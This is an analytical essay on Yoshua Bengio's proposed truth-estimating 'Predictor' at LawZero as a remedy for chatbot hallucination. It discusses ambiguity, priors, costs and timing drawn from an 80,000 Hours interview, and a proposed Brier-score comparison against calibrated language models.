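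Vague sentences are a problem even when each reading is either true or false. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* requires the Predictor to treat ambiguity as uncertainty. Suppose "the new library is large" is 95% likely to be true if it means large for the town and 1% likely if it means large for the country. If both readings are equally plausible, the Predictor should answer 48%. Someone who saw only that number might think there is little evidence about the library's size. A chatbot could instead ask which meaning the user intended.

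The paper also accepts that a bad prior can make the posterior wrong. Plenty of independent evidence reduces this error. Suppose one system starts with a 50% probability for a theory and another starts with 0.1%, and each independent observation is ten times as likely if the theory is true. After three such observations, the first system gives the theory a probability of 99.9% and the second gives it 50%. After six, both give it at least 99.9%. On contested questions with only a few independent pieces of evidence, the choice of prior could still determine the answer. Language models have the same problem, since their training also favors some conclusions over others when the evidence is thin.

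If the Explainer omits an important explanation, the averaged answer can be badly overconfident. Bengio said the system would also estimate how far to trust each answer, so that the surrounding software could reject unreliable ones. This would help if the system can detect when its list of explanations is incomplete. But if the same network produces both the answer and the margin of error, the margin may also fail to account for the missing explanation.

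### Cost and timing

Bengio expects training the estimator to cost about as much as training a language model of the same size, since only the data format and the objective change. He and Wiblin agreed in the 80,000 Hours interview that using the estimator to check an existing AI system would roughly double the total cost. He thought a checker specialized in predicting harm could be smaller. A checker for hallucinations could not specialize as much, because people ask chatbots about all kinds of subjects.

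Answering questions would also take computing power. If a reply contains 30 claims and the system averages over ten sets of five explanatory statements for each claim, the Predictor has to make about 1,500 estimates. A developer could reduce that number by averaging only for claims that are important or in doubt.

At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and expected talks with governments to bring the total to hundreds of millions. Bengio thought this would pay for a proof of concept, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. He expected such a model to be more capable than a language model of the same size, because knowledge of causes still applies when circumstances change. Wiblin was skeptical, since AI companies would presumably invest in a method that made their models better. Bengio replied that he had not yet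 published the mathematics and that fierce competition kept the companies focused on small improvements to what they already do.

The Predictor might be finished too late to matter. Bengio plans to release something useful early, starting with the contextualization software and a small or fine-tuned safety checker, and to strengthen the guarantees later. He argued that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies the attempt, which is a good reason to pursue the project for safety but a weaker reason to choose it as a remedy for hallucination. Behavioral fixes keep improving, and a truth estimator would have to beat the chatbots that exist when it is ready.

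### The experiment that would decide

LawZero plans to do part of this comparison. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described training models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch on contextualized data, then comparing their honesty and capability with those of an open model of the same size trained on the same text. His team would also fine-tune larger existing models. They had already found that most open models did worse on standard tests after a little fine-tuning on any data, perhaps because their developers had overfitted them to those tests. A fair comparison would therefore fine-tune the ordinary model equally.

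LawZero's research list in November 2026 included no such comparison, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* reports none.

Beating an ordinary model would also prove little about the cheaper fixes. Damani and colleagues greatly improved a model's calibration just by changing its reward, so the opponent should be a language model trained to state calibrated confidence. A third model would show whether any gain came from the labeled data or from the new objective:

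| Model | Training text | Training objective |
|---|---|---|
| Truth estimator | Contextualized | Approximate the posterior, with the truth of each claim as a latent variable |
| Calibrated language model | Ordinary | Predict text, then state accurate confidence on graded questions |
| Calibrated language model with labeled sources | Contextualized | Predict text, then state accurate confidence on graded questions |

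All three would need the same underlying text, up to the same date, and the same computing power for training and for each answer. The truth estimator's data should also include the graded questions and their answers. The researchers would then ask for the probabilities of statements whose truth became known only after that date, such as that a drug trial would succeed or a published finding would hold up. Some of these should be claims that many sources had repeated or copied. They could ask some questions twice, once neutrally and once after a user has expressed an opinion.

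Evaluators should select claims in advance and score all of them, not only the popular beliefs that turned out to be false. Suppose 10 of 100 accepted findings later fail. A model that gave each finding a 90% chance of holding up would have a Brier score of 0.09, and one that gave each 50% would have a much worse score of 0.25. On the ten failures alone, the scores would be 0.81 and 0.25, so the second model would look better.

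The test would also need many questions. If the difference between two models' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, the average difference over 1,600 independent questions would have a standard error of 0.005. An advantage of 0.01 would be just large enough to detect with reasonable confidence.

If the truth estimator clearly beat both language models, especially on claims that many sources had repeated or copied, that would be strong evidence for Bengio's approach. If it beat only the model trained on ordinary text, developers could get the benefit by labeling their sources and otherwise keeping their present methods. A three-way tie would mean that the estimator was no more accurate at that scale, although it might still be safer. Claims that nobody can ever settle would remain untested, so users would have to judge how far to trust each method on them from its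 record on claims that people could check.
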